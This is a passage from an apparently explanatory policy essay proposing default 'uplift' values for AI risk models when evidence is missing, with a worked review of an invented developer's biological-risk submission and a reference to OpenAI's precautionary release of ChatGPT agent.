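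This still leaves the newest and most capable model without a trial when it is ready for release. The developer can use the default value, release the model with strong safeguards and run the trial afterwards. The EU chapter generally requires developers to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, so the next update would be a natural deadline for the results. For downloadable models, the trial has to come before release, because users can remove the safeguards.

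An expired result can still give an expert panel a starting point, but the developer shouldn't present it as a measurement of the new model.

### Default values

> **Default value.** If a parameter lacks the evidence its tier requires, the risk model must use the default value, or the upper limit of the available evidence if that is higher.

Here are some possible defaults.

| Missing evidence | Default |
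|---|---|
| Chance of success with AI, for people or agents | Ten times the odds of success without AI |
| Chance of success without AI | The end of the plausible range that gives the higher risk |
| Number of attacks with AI | Twice the baseline, or ten times if an agent can carry out the whole attack |
| Harm per success with AI | The largest loss on record from a similar attack |

The first default uses odds so that the result can't exceed 100%. The factor of ten is higher than 6.9, the upper limit from the computer-based biology study, to allow for newer models. For the ransomware step with a 20% baseline, the default chance of success would be 71%. The invented expert panel's cautious value was lower, at 64%, so a developer that needed only tier 1 evidence would still benefit from holding the panel.

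These defaults are somewhat arbitrary, but a risk model needs a value for every parameter, and leaving uplift out has the same effect as setting it to 1. A default that is too low is a more serious problem, because a developer that suspects its model increases the odds thirtyfold will prefer a default of ten to an honest trial. The standards body should therefore review the defaults at least once a year and raise them whenever a sound study finds a larger effect.

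Some developers already act without conclusive evidence. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. OpenAI treated the system as having "High" biological and chemical capability, the level at which it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no definitive evidence that the system could do this, but released it with the safeguards for that level as a precaution.

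OpenAI's decision shows that a cautious assumption doesn't have to prevent a release. But OpenAI chose to make that assumption, and a competitor with the same evidence could have waited for proof before doing so. The classification was also a category, which doesn't give a risk model a number to use. The EU chapter refers to the precautionary principle for risks where missing or poor data "does not yet permit a complete assessment", but doesn't set a value either. A default value in a standard would require developers to make the cautious assumption and specify how much uplift to assume.

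### Reviewing an invented submission

Suppose a developer submits a risk model for biological attacks aided by a new AI system. In the model, one group attempts an attack every ten years on average. Without AI, 5% of groups complete the laboratory work. A fifth of those go on to cause an outbreak, which kills 10,000 people. This gives 10 expected deaths a year, below the standard's limit of 25.

The developer assumes that groups using its new model also have a 5% chance of completing the laboratory work, so the uplift is 1. It cites a randomized trial of a model it released 18 months earlier, in which 2 of 40 people succeeded with AI and 2 of 40 succeeded without it. Because the old model scored 96% on a virology benchmark and the new one scored 97%, the developer argues that the two models are equally capable and that the trial still applies.

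The submission needs tier 3 evidence, because an outbreak could kill more than 1,000 people and cautious values would put the risk above the limit. The success rate with AI is also decisive, because a rate above 12.5% would mean more than 25 deaths a year, and the 95% interval for the trial's AI group extends to about 17%, or 34 deaths a year.

| Clause | Finding | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted sources | Fails: the trial was too small to rule out a success rate above 12.5% | Run a larger trial |
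| Substitutes | Fails: the new model passed the benchmark, so the score cannot replace a trial | Use the benchmark only as background |
| Hazardous information | Passes: participants made a harmless virus, and the regulator has the full report | None |
| Bridging argument | Fails: participants had no scientific training, but the specification describes biology graduates | Recruit graduates, or estimate the difference |
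| Independence | Passes: an outside laboratory ran the trial, and its staff scored the results without knowing who had AI | None |
| Registration and disclosure | Fails: the register contains a second trial that ended early, which the submission does not mention | Submit its results |
| Expiry | Fails: the developer used only one benchmark, and both models are close to its maximum score | Compare the models on two harder benchmarks |

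The default value therefore applies. Odds of 5 to 95 become 50 to 95, which is a success rate of about 34%. Expected deaths rise to 69 a year, well above the limit.

The quickest way to bring the risk below the limit is to add safeguards. If a group that can't get past them still has a 5% chance of success, the safeguards need to stop about three quarters of groups from getting help. The developer would have to support that figure with red-team tests, but it could release the model without waiting for another trial.

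Fixing only the expiry problem wouldn't be enough. Suppose the new model scores no higher than the old one on two harder benchmarks, so the old trial covers it. Raising the trial's upper limit of 17% by a quarter gives 21%, or about 42 deaths a year. The developer would still have to explain the difference between the participants and biology graduates.

A new trial of biology graduates using the current model would solve both problems. With 200 people in the AI group, up to 15 could succeed without pushing the upper limit past 12.5%. If the true success rate is still 5%, there is about a 95% chance that the upper limit would stay at or below 12.5%. The trial would also need a comparison group, partly to check that its task isn't much harder than the one used to set the 5% baseline.

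Even a bad result could help the developer. If 40 of the 200 people succeeded, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 26%, which would put the estimate at 52 deaths a year. The model would still need safeguards, but they would have to stop only about two thirds of groups instead of three quarters.
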